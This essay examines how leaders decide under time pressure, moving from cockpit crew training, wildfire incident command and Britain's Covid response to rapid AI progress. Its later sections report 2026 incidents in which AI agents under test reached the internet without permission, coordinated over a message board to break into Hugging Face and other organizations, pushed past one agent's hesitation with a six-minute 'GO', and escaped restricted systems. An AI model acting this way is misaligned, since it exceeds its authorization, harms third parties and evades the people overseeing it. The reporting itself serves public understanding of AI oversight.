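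In 1999, Dale Rhoda and Margo Pawlak found a similar pattern in almost 2,000 encounters between airliners and thunderstorms near Dallas–Fort Worth airport. Pilots flew into the storm in about two-thirds of cases. They were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, behind schedule or following another plane. Some of them probably judged correctly that the storm was weak, but a flight's delay doesn't affect how dangerous a storm is.

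Airlines try to prevent plan continuation with limits that crews agree in advance. If a plane is not at the right speed and on the right path by a set height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet, the crew should climb away and try again. Research for the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews did so in only about 3% of approaches that broke the limits. Most of the other 97% land safely, so crews learn that they can ignore the rule. A limit is therefore likely to work better if someone other than the person carrying out the plan has to call out a breach, and if managers look into the cases where people ignored the limit without harm.

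### Three emergencies

In July 1989, the tail engine of United Flight 232 broke apart and destroyed all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no normal way to steer. They had no procedure for this because the designers had considered it practically impossible. Captain Al Haynes accepted help from Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger. Fitch steered imprecisely by changing the power of the two remaining engines, while Haynes and the first officer worked the controls and planned the landing. The flight engineer talked to maintenance staff. The plane broke up on the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

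Captain Al Haynes gave crew resource management (CRM) training much of the credit for saving lives when United Airlines Flight 232 crash-landed in 1989, and the NTSB also saw the crew's teamwork as a sign of the training's value. Pilots who tried the same landing in a simulator could not do it reliably. Daylight and good weather helped the crew, and an instructor happened to be on board. But a captain who felt he had to solve the problem alone would have made less use of some of these advantages.

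US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York in January 2009 and lost almost all power in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls from his first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, who started the checklist for restarting the engines. Skiles had just completed his training on that type of plane, so the checklist was fresh in his mind. Sullenberger considered two airports, decided he couldn't reach either, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the birds struck. All 155 people survived.

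With so little time, Sullenberger relied on recognition-primed decisions rather than a structured method like FORDEC. He asked Skiles for ideas, but Skiles had none. Skiles finished only about a third of the checklist, which was written for a failure above 20,000 feet, while the birds had struck below 3,000. Sullenberger started a backup generator before the checklist called for it, which kept the flight controls fully powered. In simulations for the NTSB, some pilots who turned back immediately reached an airport, but an attempt that allowed 35 seconds to assess the situation failed.

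Crew training did not prevent the crash of Air France Flight 447, which went down in the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the speed sensors and made the autopilot disconnect. The captain had left to rest without making clear how his two copilots should share the work. The speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the copilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and the plane was losing speed. It stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. At one point the other copilot took control, and the first took it back without saying so.

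The captain returned about a minute and a half after the trouble began, too late to work out what was happening, and the plane hit the sea less than three minutes later. The crew failed to make sense of the situation, and poor coordination made this worse. But the copilots had also never practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable speed readings there, and even pilots who share information perfectly will struggle if neither knows what it means.

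### How well does the training work?

Pilots generally like crew resource management (CRM) training and agree more with its principles afterwards. A meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and his colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The change in attitudes may not last, however. Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their training and found that support for the basic ideas had declined, even among those who took refresher courses. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected CRM, and remedial training had little effect on them.

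Behaviour is better evidence, but crews may cooperate well in a simulator because an examiner is watching, so Helmreich and his co-authors preferred to observe ordinary flights where the pilots' jobs were not at stake. These observations showed that behaviour improved when the training included simulator practice and regular refreshers, but also that many pilots ignored what they had learned about automation. In *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), Eduardo Salas and his colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations from aviation and other fields. They found mixed results for learning and behaviour, and concluded that the training's impact was still unknown.

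Accidents are so rare that it is especially hard to show that CRM prevents them. Suppose an airline has one serious accident every two years on average, and training halves the risk. The expected number over ten years falls from five to 2.5. But even if the training did nothing, there would be about a 12% chance of two or fewer accidents, and if it did halve the risk, about an 11% chance of five or more. Airlines also bought more reliable planes and better collision warnings in the decades when they adopted CRM, which makes its effect harder to isolate. Pooling many airlines would give more accidents to count, but their courses differ too much to treat as one programme.

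Effects on outcomes are easier to detect in hospitals, because deaths after surgery are more common than plane crashes. Julia Neily and her colleagues (2010) studied American veterans' hospitals that had introduced team training with briefings and checklists. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in 74 trained hospitals and by 7% in 34 that had not yet had the training. But the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the trained hospitals' improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad period. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, combined studies of emergency and other acute care and found large gains in knowledge and behaviour, but too little evidence to say whether patients did better.

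### Checklists in the operating theatre

The strongest controlled evidence for any of these tools comes from a trial of written checklists. Alexander Arriaga and his colleagues (2013) put 17 surgical teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding or cardiac arrest. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with checklists and the other half from memory. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with checklists.

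Medical Xpress (2013) notes that surgeons had usually relied on memory in such emergencies, whereas pilots use a checklist. The trial suggests that a written aid can help skilled people even when they are in a hurry. It doesn't show how many patients would have lived, because the patients were simulated. The scoring also favoured the checklists somewhat, since it counted steps that the lists told teams to take. The researchers had also written a checklist for each crisis, and a team that misdiagnoses a patient could correctly follow the wrong one.

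### From the cockpit to the cabinet

Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators every few months, but most finance ministers face their first bank run without having practised for one. Ministers can work out some things in advance, such as how to reach everyone at night or who can authorize an emergency loan, but they often can't rehearse the decision itself.

People in a cockpit also share the goal of landing safely, since they would all suffer in a crash. Ministers and board members may want different outcomes, and some may gain if a colleague's plan fails. A prime minister can therefore mistake a sincere warning for a rival's manoeuvre, or the other way round. Helmreich and colleagues found that American CRM courses worked much less well in countries where juniors hesitate to question their superiors. Ministers who owe their jobs to the prime minister may also hesitate to speak up,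 however many courses they take.

Feedback is also slower in government than in aviation. A pilot who lowers the nose sees the speed rise within seconds, and an instructor can replay a mistake the same afternoon. A cabinet that guarantees its country's banks may not learn the cost for two years, and by then its members may have left office.

Some simpler habits don't depend on rehearsal, shared goals or fast feedback. One person can watch whatever is running out, such as fuel, a bank's cash or a reactor's cooling capacity, and tell everyone how many hours remain. Officials can also repeat an instruction before they act on it. At Fukushima, Takekuro told Yoshida to stop injecting seawater, though the prime minister had not ordered this. Yoshida could have asked, "Is the prime minister ordering me to stop?"

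## Do incident command systems and standing crisis bodies make fast decisions better?

Three people in a cockpit can agree on who does what in a short briefing, but a large wildfire may bring in hundreds of people from agencies with different radios, ranks and bosses, and someone has to organize them while the fire spreads. American emergency services use the incident command system (ICS), a standard set of jobs and reporting lines that grows and shrinks with the emergency. Some governments also keep standing bodies for national crises, so that ministers don't have to work out how to operate on the first day.

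### Seventeen fires in thirteen days

The incident command system (ICS) grew out of 17 major fires in southern California between 22 September and 4 October 1970. They burned half a million acres, destroyed nearly 700 buildings and killed 16 people. Chase (1980) reports in *FIRESCOPE* that the fire services cooperated willingly but not very effectively. Nobody had current information on all the fires, so it was hard to decide where to send scarce crews. Radio channels were overloaded, and agencies used different terms and procedures. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System*, too many people also reported to one supervisor, and probably the worst problem was that objectives were unclear or missing.

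Congress paid for research, and seven agencies joined a programme called FIRESCOPE to design a better system. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* dates their formal agreement on common terms and procedures to 1976, six years after the fires. These would have been hard to settle during a fire. Chang (2015), in *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, explains that agencies across the country adopted ICS later because a presidential directive made it a condition of federal preparedness funding. Some may therefore have adopted it mainly on paper.

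### From one crew to sixty

The incident command system (ICS) divides the work into five functions. The incident commander sets objectives and is responsible for the whole response. Operations (originally "suppression and rescue") does the work in the field, planning tracks the situation and prepares for what comes next, logistics finds people and supplies, and finance handles the costs. The commander keeps any job that nobody else has taken on.

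| Time | The fire | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 14.00 | One crew finds burning grass. | The crew's captain is the incident commander and does all five jobs. |
| 14.40 | Five crews are there, and houses lie downwind. | A senior officer gets a briefing from the captain, takes command and announces it by radio. The captain now runs operations. |
| 17.00 | Twenty crews are working. | The commander appoints people to run planning and logistics. The crews form four teams of five. |
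| 21.00 | Sixty crews are working. The fire enters a national forest, and the sheriff must evacuate the town. | The county fire chief, a Forest Service officer and the sheriff set joint objectives. One operations chief directs the crews. |
| 06.00 next day | A new twelve-hour operational period begins. | Supervisors get a written plan with objectives such as "keep the fire west of the river" and "empty the town by noon". |
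| Day four | Five crews remain. | The commander closes the sections nobody needs and hands over to a captain. |

The arrangement at 21.00 is a unified command. Agencies with separate legal powers agree on shared goals and on what each will contribute, as *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* describes it. Each agency keeps its authority, but a single organization responds to the fire.

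Supervisors normally direct three to seven people or units, and five is the usual target. Suppose sixty crews each need a minute of their supervisor's radio time every half hour. A single supervisor would need an hour to hear each half hour's reports. If the crews are grouped into twelve teams of five, and the teams into three divisions, each team leader listens for five minutes and the operations chief hears three summaries.

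This takes sixteen supervisors, and messages pass through more people. A crew's warning needs three transmissions to reach the operations chief. If each has a 5% chance of losing something important, about 14% of warnings arrive incomplete. Using common terms and repeating messages back should reduce that figure. Under ICS, for example, a "strike team" might be five engines under one leader, so a commander can ask another agency for one and know what will arrive.

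### How a bureaucracy can improvise

In a 2001 study of one fire department, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts examined how ICS, with its many rules and ranks, could adapt to a changing fire. Part of the answer was that firefighters could quickly reorganize, adding positions as the incident grew and moving people between roles. A junior officer who knew most about a problem could make the decisions about it while the formal ranks stayed the same. If a plan failed, the commander could pull everyone out, regroup and start again.

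The department also let crews improvise if this served the commander's objectives and did not endanger others. Commanders worked to maintain a shared understanding of the incident, so crews could judge whether improvising was safe. At Mann Gulch, Dodge's escape fire was a brilliant improvisation, but his men lacked this shared understanding.

This study covered a single department, whose members shared training and habits, so it shows how ICS can work among people who know it well. FireRescue1, a trade website, draws on the same study to warn that leaders may fill every position on the ICS chart by reflex and use up the people they need to fight the fire.

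Fixed planning periods are another weakness. In *Learning From a 10-Year-Old Report*, the emergency manager Riecker recounts fire chief Charles Bailey's argument that planners accept an early picture of the situation and then cannot adjust to changes until the next period. Riecker thinks Bailey has a point. If conditions change every three hours, a twelve-hour plan is out of date most of the time unless someone is assigned to revise it.

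### Where it works, and Katrina

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined the use of the incident command system (ICS) in nine disasters where federal search-and-rescue teams had worked, and judged it a partial solution. ICS worked best when its users already belonged to one community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or ways of working emerged during the response. Firefighters at a burning building meet those conditions, but the mix of volunteers, churches, soldiers and three levels of government in a flooded city does not. Buck and colleagues therefore concluded that the federal attempt to base all disaster management on ICS would probably not succeed as intended.

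Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf coast in August 2005, was an early test of that attempt. Failures of communication and coordination among four separate command structures probably increased the storm's toll of 1,833 deaths and $125 billion of damage, according to *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023). ICS is supposed to prevent these failures by having one organization per incident. But many officials had little practice with the system, and the storm had knocked out much of the telephone and radio network it depends on.

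The Coast Guard did much better in the same disaster, rescuing or evacuating more than 33,000 people. It had moved its aircraft out of the storm's path and brought them back as soon as the wind was safe to fly in. Standard training let crews from different stations fly together immediately, and local commanders could start rescues without waiting for orders. Its task was also clearer than the rest of the government's, since crews who saw people on a roof knew to rescue them.

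In *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, Moynihan (2007) looked at several emergencies to find out when ICS succeeds. One was a 2002 outbreak in California of Newcastle disease, a viral disease of poultry. State and federal vets, many of them new to ICS, used it to run a campaign that killed more than three million birds and eliminated the virus in about a year. They had months to learn the system and get to know one another, while responders in New Orleans did not, because people were drowning on the first day.

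Moynihan also notes that although responders did not use ICS successfully in Katrina, none of the official reviews questioned the approach itself. If reviewers credit the system for every success and blame poor training for every failure, they cannot learn from any disaster whether the system is at fault. *Lessons We Don't Learn* argues that responders can predict what will go wrong in a major incident, including failed communications and fractured command, because the same problems come up every time. Much the same problems hampered the fire services in 1970.

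### Compared with what?

Hardly any of this evidence compares ICS with another way of organizing the same response. Chase reports an early assessment that FIRESCOPE could save more than 15% of the annual cost of fire protection and losses, but that was a forecast. Chang found that most discussions of ICS are debates over its pros and cons, and that few use data. Chang also identified nine points in official ICS documents and training courses where responders' choices could make the system more rigid or more flexible, then interviewed people who had worked in it about how they make those choices. Two agencies that both report using ICS may therefore work quite differently.

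A fair test would give similar crews the same simulated emergencies under ICS and under a rival system, such as the one that Hazebroek, van ’t Padje and colleagues (2015) present for Dutch firefighters in *Situational incident command in the Fire Service*. The test should include an emergency that looks routine but isn't, because a system that helps crews carry out a plan very well might also help them carry out the wrong one faster. Until someone runs such tests, the best-supported claim is only that common terms and clear roles help people who have practised with them when the task is one they recognize.

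### COBR, SAGE and the lost month

Disease outbreaks are harder to fit into this structure, because a large part of the work is finding out what is happening. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recast the ICS roles for such emergencies, including the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Britain instead uses COBR, a meeting of whichever ministers, officials and agencies a crisis requires, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR has no legal powers. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises it, usually by agreeing on a single view that the chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer take to ministers.

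SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 and COBR on 24 January, a week before Britain confirmed its first cases. But the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair COBR until 2 March, and he ordered people to stay at home only on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decision-making called February "a lost month" and judged that the seriousness of the threat should have been clear by the end of January.

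Some of the delay came from bad information. On 13 March SAGE realized that its data were five to seven days old and that there were more cases than it had thought. On 16 March it believed that cases might be doubling every five or six days. A week later it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three or four days. If infections double every five and a half days, a week's delay multiplies them by about 2.4, and if they double every three and a half days, by four. Ministers could therefore have seen from the slower estimate alone that a week's delay would do serious harm.

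The advice also encouraged delay. Officials worried that people would tire of restrictions that began too soon, but the Inquiry found that this idea had no basis in behavioural science. SAGE's advice also suffered because the government had not clearly stated its goals. Scientists can estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, but that estimate cannot settle whether preventing them justifies closing schools for three months. Ministers who said they were following the science either did not make that choice or left it to people who had no mandate to make it.

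The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down on 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July, by about 23,000, or 48%. This matches a model that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021, in which locking down a week earlier cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400). The number of deaths avoided could therefore range from roughly 10,000 to 33,000. The Inquiry also thought that stricter measures before 16 March might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

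The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections were probably already falling before 23 March, as people stayed at home by choice or on government advice. If he is right, the legal order mattered less than the Inquiry thought, although earlier advice could still have saved many lives. The estimate of 23,000 also comes from one model and stops on 1 July. Some people who escaped infection in the spring might have died the following winter, before they could be vaccinated. The case that Britain acted too late is still strong, because it depends mainly on how fast the virus was spreading.

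### Taiwan's command centre

Taiwan activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January 2020, only two days before SAGE first met, but then acted very differently. Officials had been checking passengers on flights from Wuhan since 31 December. The centre banned mask exports on 24 January, started rationing masks in early February and linked travel records to the health insurance database so doctors could see where patients had been. Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook counted at least 124 measures in about five weeks. Seven of Taiwan's more than 23 million people died of Covid-19 in 2020.

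This speed relied on preparation after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Taiwan had set up a permanent national health command centre in 2004. The law let an epidemic command centre direct other ministries and take control of supplies, and hospitals had practised for outbreaks. Officials also distrusted early reports from China, so they sent two experts to Wuhan in mid-January.

Britain had also prepared, but the Inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans dealt mainly with influenza and gave little thought to stopping the spread of a disease. Taiwan was lucky that the new virus resembled the one it had rehearsed for. The same centre, with the same powers, did less well in May 2021, when a more contagious variant got past Taiwan's border controls and few people had been able to get a vaccine. The death toll passed 800 by the end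 of the year.

COBR and SAGE gave Britain a place to meet, a route for evidence and a regular rhythm within days of the first alarm. Japan's off-site centre did not provide even these basics in 2011. But a body can meet on time, with everyone in the right role, and still misjudge how fast a disease is spreading or avoid saying what it is willing to sacrifice. Someone at each meeting should therefore be assigned to look for signs that the group has misread the problem. The minister in charge should also write down what matters most, and what the government will give up for it, before asking experts how to achieve it.

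## Has rapid AI progress begun to force decisions within days?

British ministers had two months between COBR's first meeting on the coronavirus and the order to stay at home. If AI speeds up technological change enough, leaders could face several decisions of that size every year, with much less time for each. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this is likely and that governments should prepare for it now.

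### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that advanced AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. The research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have roughly 2.5 times as much computing power to run models and need about a tenth as much for the same work. If AI systems one day do as much research as all human researchers, the combined total would be about 13 times as large a year later at these rates.

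People would not think or hold meetings faster, though, and many institutions have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. This may be one reason a key 2020 meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

To show what such a speed-up would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis shrink to about 31 hours, and Kennedy's six and a half days of secret debate to less than 16. His brother thought that even a full day of debate would have led to a much riskier choice. The danger comes from events speeding up while people's thinking does not, as if the century had run at its normal pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

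The example probably exaggerates how much shorter a single crisis would be. Soviet ships would not have crossed the Atlantic in a tenth of the time, and Khrushchev would have needed just as long to reconsider. Faster technological change would mainly increase the number of decisions. Suppose a ministry faces one major new technology a year and spends three months deciding what to do about it. If it faced ten a year and took them one at a time, it would have about five weeks for each, which is far less than before but still not days. Deadlines of days or hours are more likely when the technology acts quickly, as software does in a cyberattack.

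### Reasons to expect more time

Technology may not advance as fast as the argument assumes. The growth rates are recent trends, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the largest training runs to hit limits such as electricity supply, probably within a decade. Also, 13 times as much research does not guarantee 13 times as many discoveries.

Physical work is another bottleneck. If a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, making the thinking a hundred times faster still leaves just over eight years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, and faster in mathematics and computer science. Computer science includes cyberattacks and AI development, where faster progress could be dangerous.

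Developers and governments can also slow down. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, although he considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would probably require an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. A company can therefore gain weeks by slowing down on its own, but whether it can gain years depends on its rivals.

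AI is progressing rapidly, but current measures don't settle how long that will last. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. By May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for one model, but it considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours. Forecasters still disagree by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming that it happens this century. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive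 within a year if trends continue.

### The board that decided in a hurry

An early rushed decision at an AI company had little to do with the speed of AI progress. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they thought he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back.

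The directors had set this deadline themselves. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The directors kept the plan secret partly because they expected Altman to organize resistance. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the firm's findings attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The summary also criticized the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

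Kennedy used secrecy to gain time for argument, but OpenAI's board does not seem to have used its secrecy to find out how employees and investors would react. The company could reverse the dismissal, but three of the four directors lost their seats. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders cannot judge how well the directors weighed their evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test, although nobody had told them to. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The test measured how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for another way to pass. This account comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its summary.

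| 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Some agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. | An internal team notices. |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's internal network. | On-call staff trace an alert to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service. | Responders find that the service has been compromised and shut it down on the 5th. Testing resumes on the 7th. |
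| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. | OpenAI does not detect the attack. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected. |
| 19–21 July | Agents gain control of part of OpenAI's research systems. | An alert on the 19th starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping tests. On the 20th they link the agents to the break-in and tell Hugging Face. OpenAI tells the public on the 21st. |
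| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

Most of the delay was in noticing the problem. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert. OpenAI began stopping the tests within about a day of the alert, so deciding instantly would have saved at most about a day. Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported that OpenAI had often run several tests at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data.

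The agents were much faster. METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began roughly three days after the first message on their main message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, so only someone already watching could have intervened in time.

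The most important human decision was probably to resume testing on 7 July. Stopping the June test would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from tests that began later. As in a hidden profile, the relevant facts were spread among different people at OpenAI. One team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, and the on-call staff had linked the June alert to such messages. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant the messages were. Pooling these facts might have persuaded them to wait.

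OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is fairer to ask whether waiting another week to test made sense given what OpenAI knew on 7 July. If that week would have cost $1 million and another escape would do $50 million of harm, waiting would be worthwhile if it had more than a 2% chance of preventing an escape. OpenAI had good reason to think the chance was higher, because it had found a serious compromise of its own systems two days earlier. The answer would be less clear if staff saw similar alarms every week and nearly all were harmless, since stopping for each one would end testing.

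### Two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's decisions about training were slower and more deliberate than its response to the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI cited the attack and its finding on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

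The second pause is harder to date. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. But according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later linked the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access in September, and said that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That would mean the pause began around 20 September. The few hours were probably the gap between two announcements, so they are weak evidence of how long OpenAI took to decide.

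During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The pause therefore gave OpenAI new information as well as more time. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, and had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards.

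On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Mowshowitz noted that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 19 November.

### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the training pause as temporary. Stopping the evaluations reduced the risk of another break-in but could also leave the company knowing less about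 what its models can do.

Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as intended), and that no incident had prompted it.

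Outsiders cannot easily check this delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It also notes that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's announcement. A false statement to investors would carry legal risks, so the delay was probably real. But the document does not show whether managers seriously considered a longer delay, or how they chose six weeks.

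### Telling the people affected

Disclosure has sometimes been much slower than containment. In August, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June. It told the government on 10 September, at least ten days after finding out and at least ten weeks after the access. Investigators may need some of that time to establish what happened. But the system's owner can check it for damage while they work, so an early, tentative warning would often be more useful than a complete account weeks later.

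The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents since July. The publicly known cases are probably unrepresentative. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. If staff caught and stopped most of these within minutes, the companies usually respond faster than the famous cases suggest. But if staff found most of them only in a later review, detection is an even bigger problem than the July attack indicates.

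Even METR's unusually detailed review covers what the agents did rather than how OpenAI's managers responded. It did not examine the company's own investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the arguments for and against resuming tests on 7 July the way historians can compare those of Kennedy's advisers.

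### Steps that can be undone

Most of the companies' responses in 2026 were reversible. The companies could restart training, resume tests and release a later model. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's September pause hurt its competitive position. Still, a short pause lets a company act before it fully understands a problem. The agents' actions were harder to undo. They had copied four private collections of code from Hugging Face, and stopping the tests did not undo the copying.

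Publishing a model for anyone to download is also irreversible. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the agents in the July attack. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability the day after publishing such a model cannot recall the downloaded copies, even though it can pause its own training within minutes.

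## What would help leaders decide about AI within days?

A developer can pause its own training within minutes, but only if someone has the authority to do so and knows what should trigger a pause. Leaders who settle such questions during an emergency lose time they need for the decision. Leaders can prepare by setting rules, running exercises, opening channels for information and using AI systems as advisers.

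### A threshold that starts the response

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

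On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The next day it announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Staff did not have to prove first that the model was dangerous, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later did by describing how Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. If OpenAI had waited for that formal finding on 1 September, the stricter rules would have started 25 days later.

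The threshold required stronger safeguards, but people still had to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI ran many of the tests itself and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards, such as account monitoring, should stop some of those attempts.

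OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can also change its rules before they become inconvenient. Anthropic had pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that pledge.

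Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that stops alone will fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

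Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. The Anthropic employee who led the revision replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had too easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The employee had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the decision was not hurried. Even if the old policy always allowed revisions, a pledge that a company can withdraw when rivals catch up offers little protection in a race, when it would matter most.

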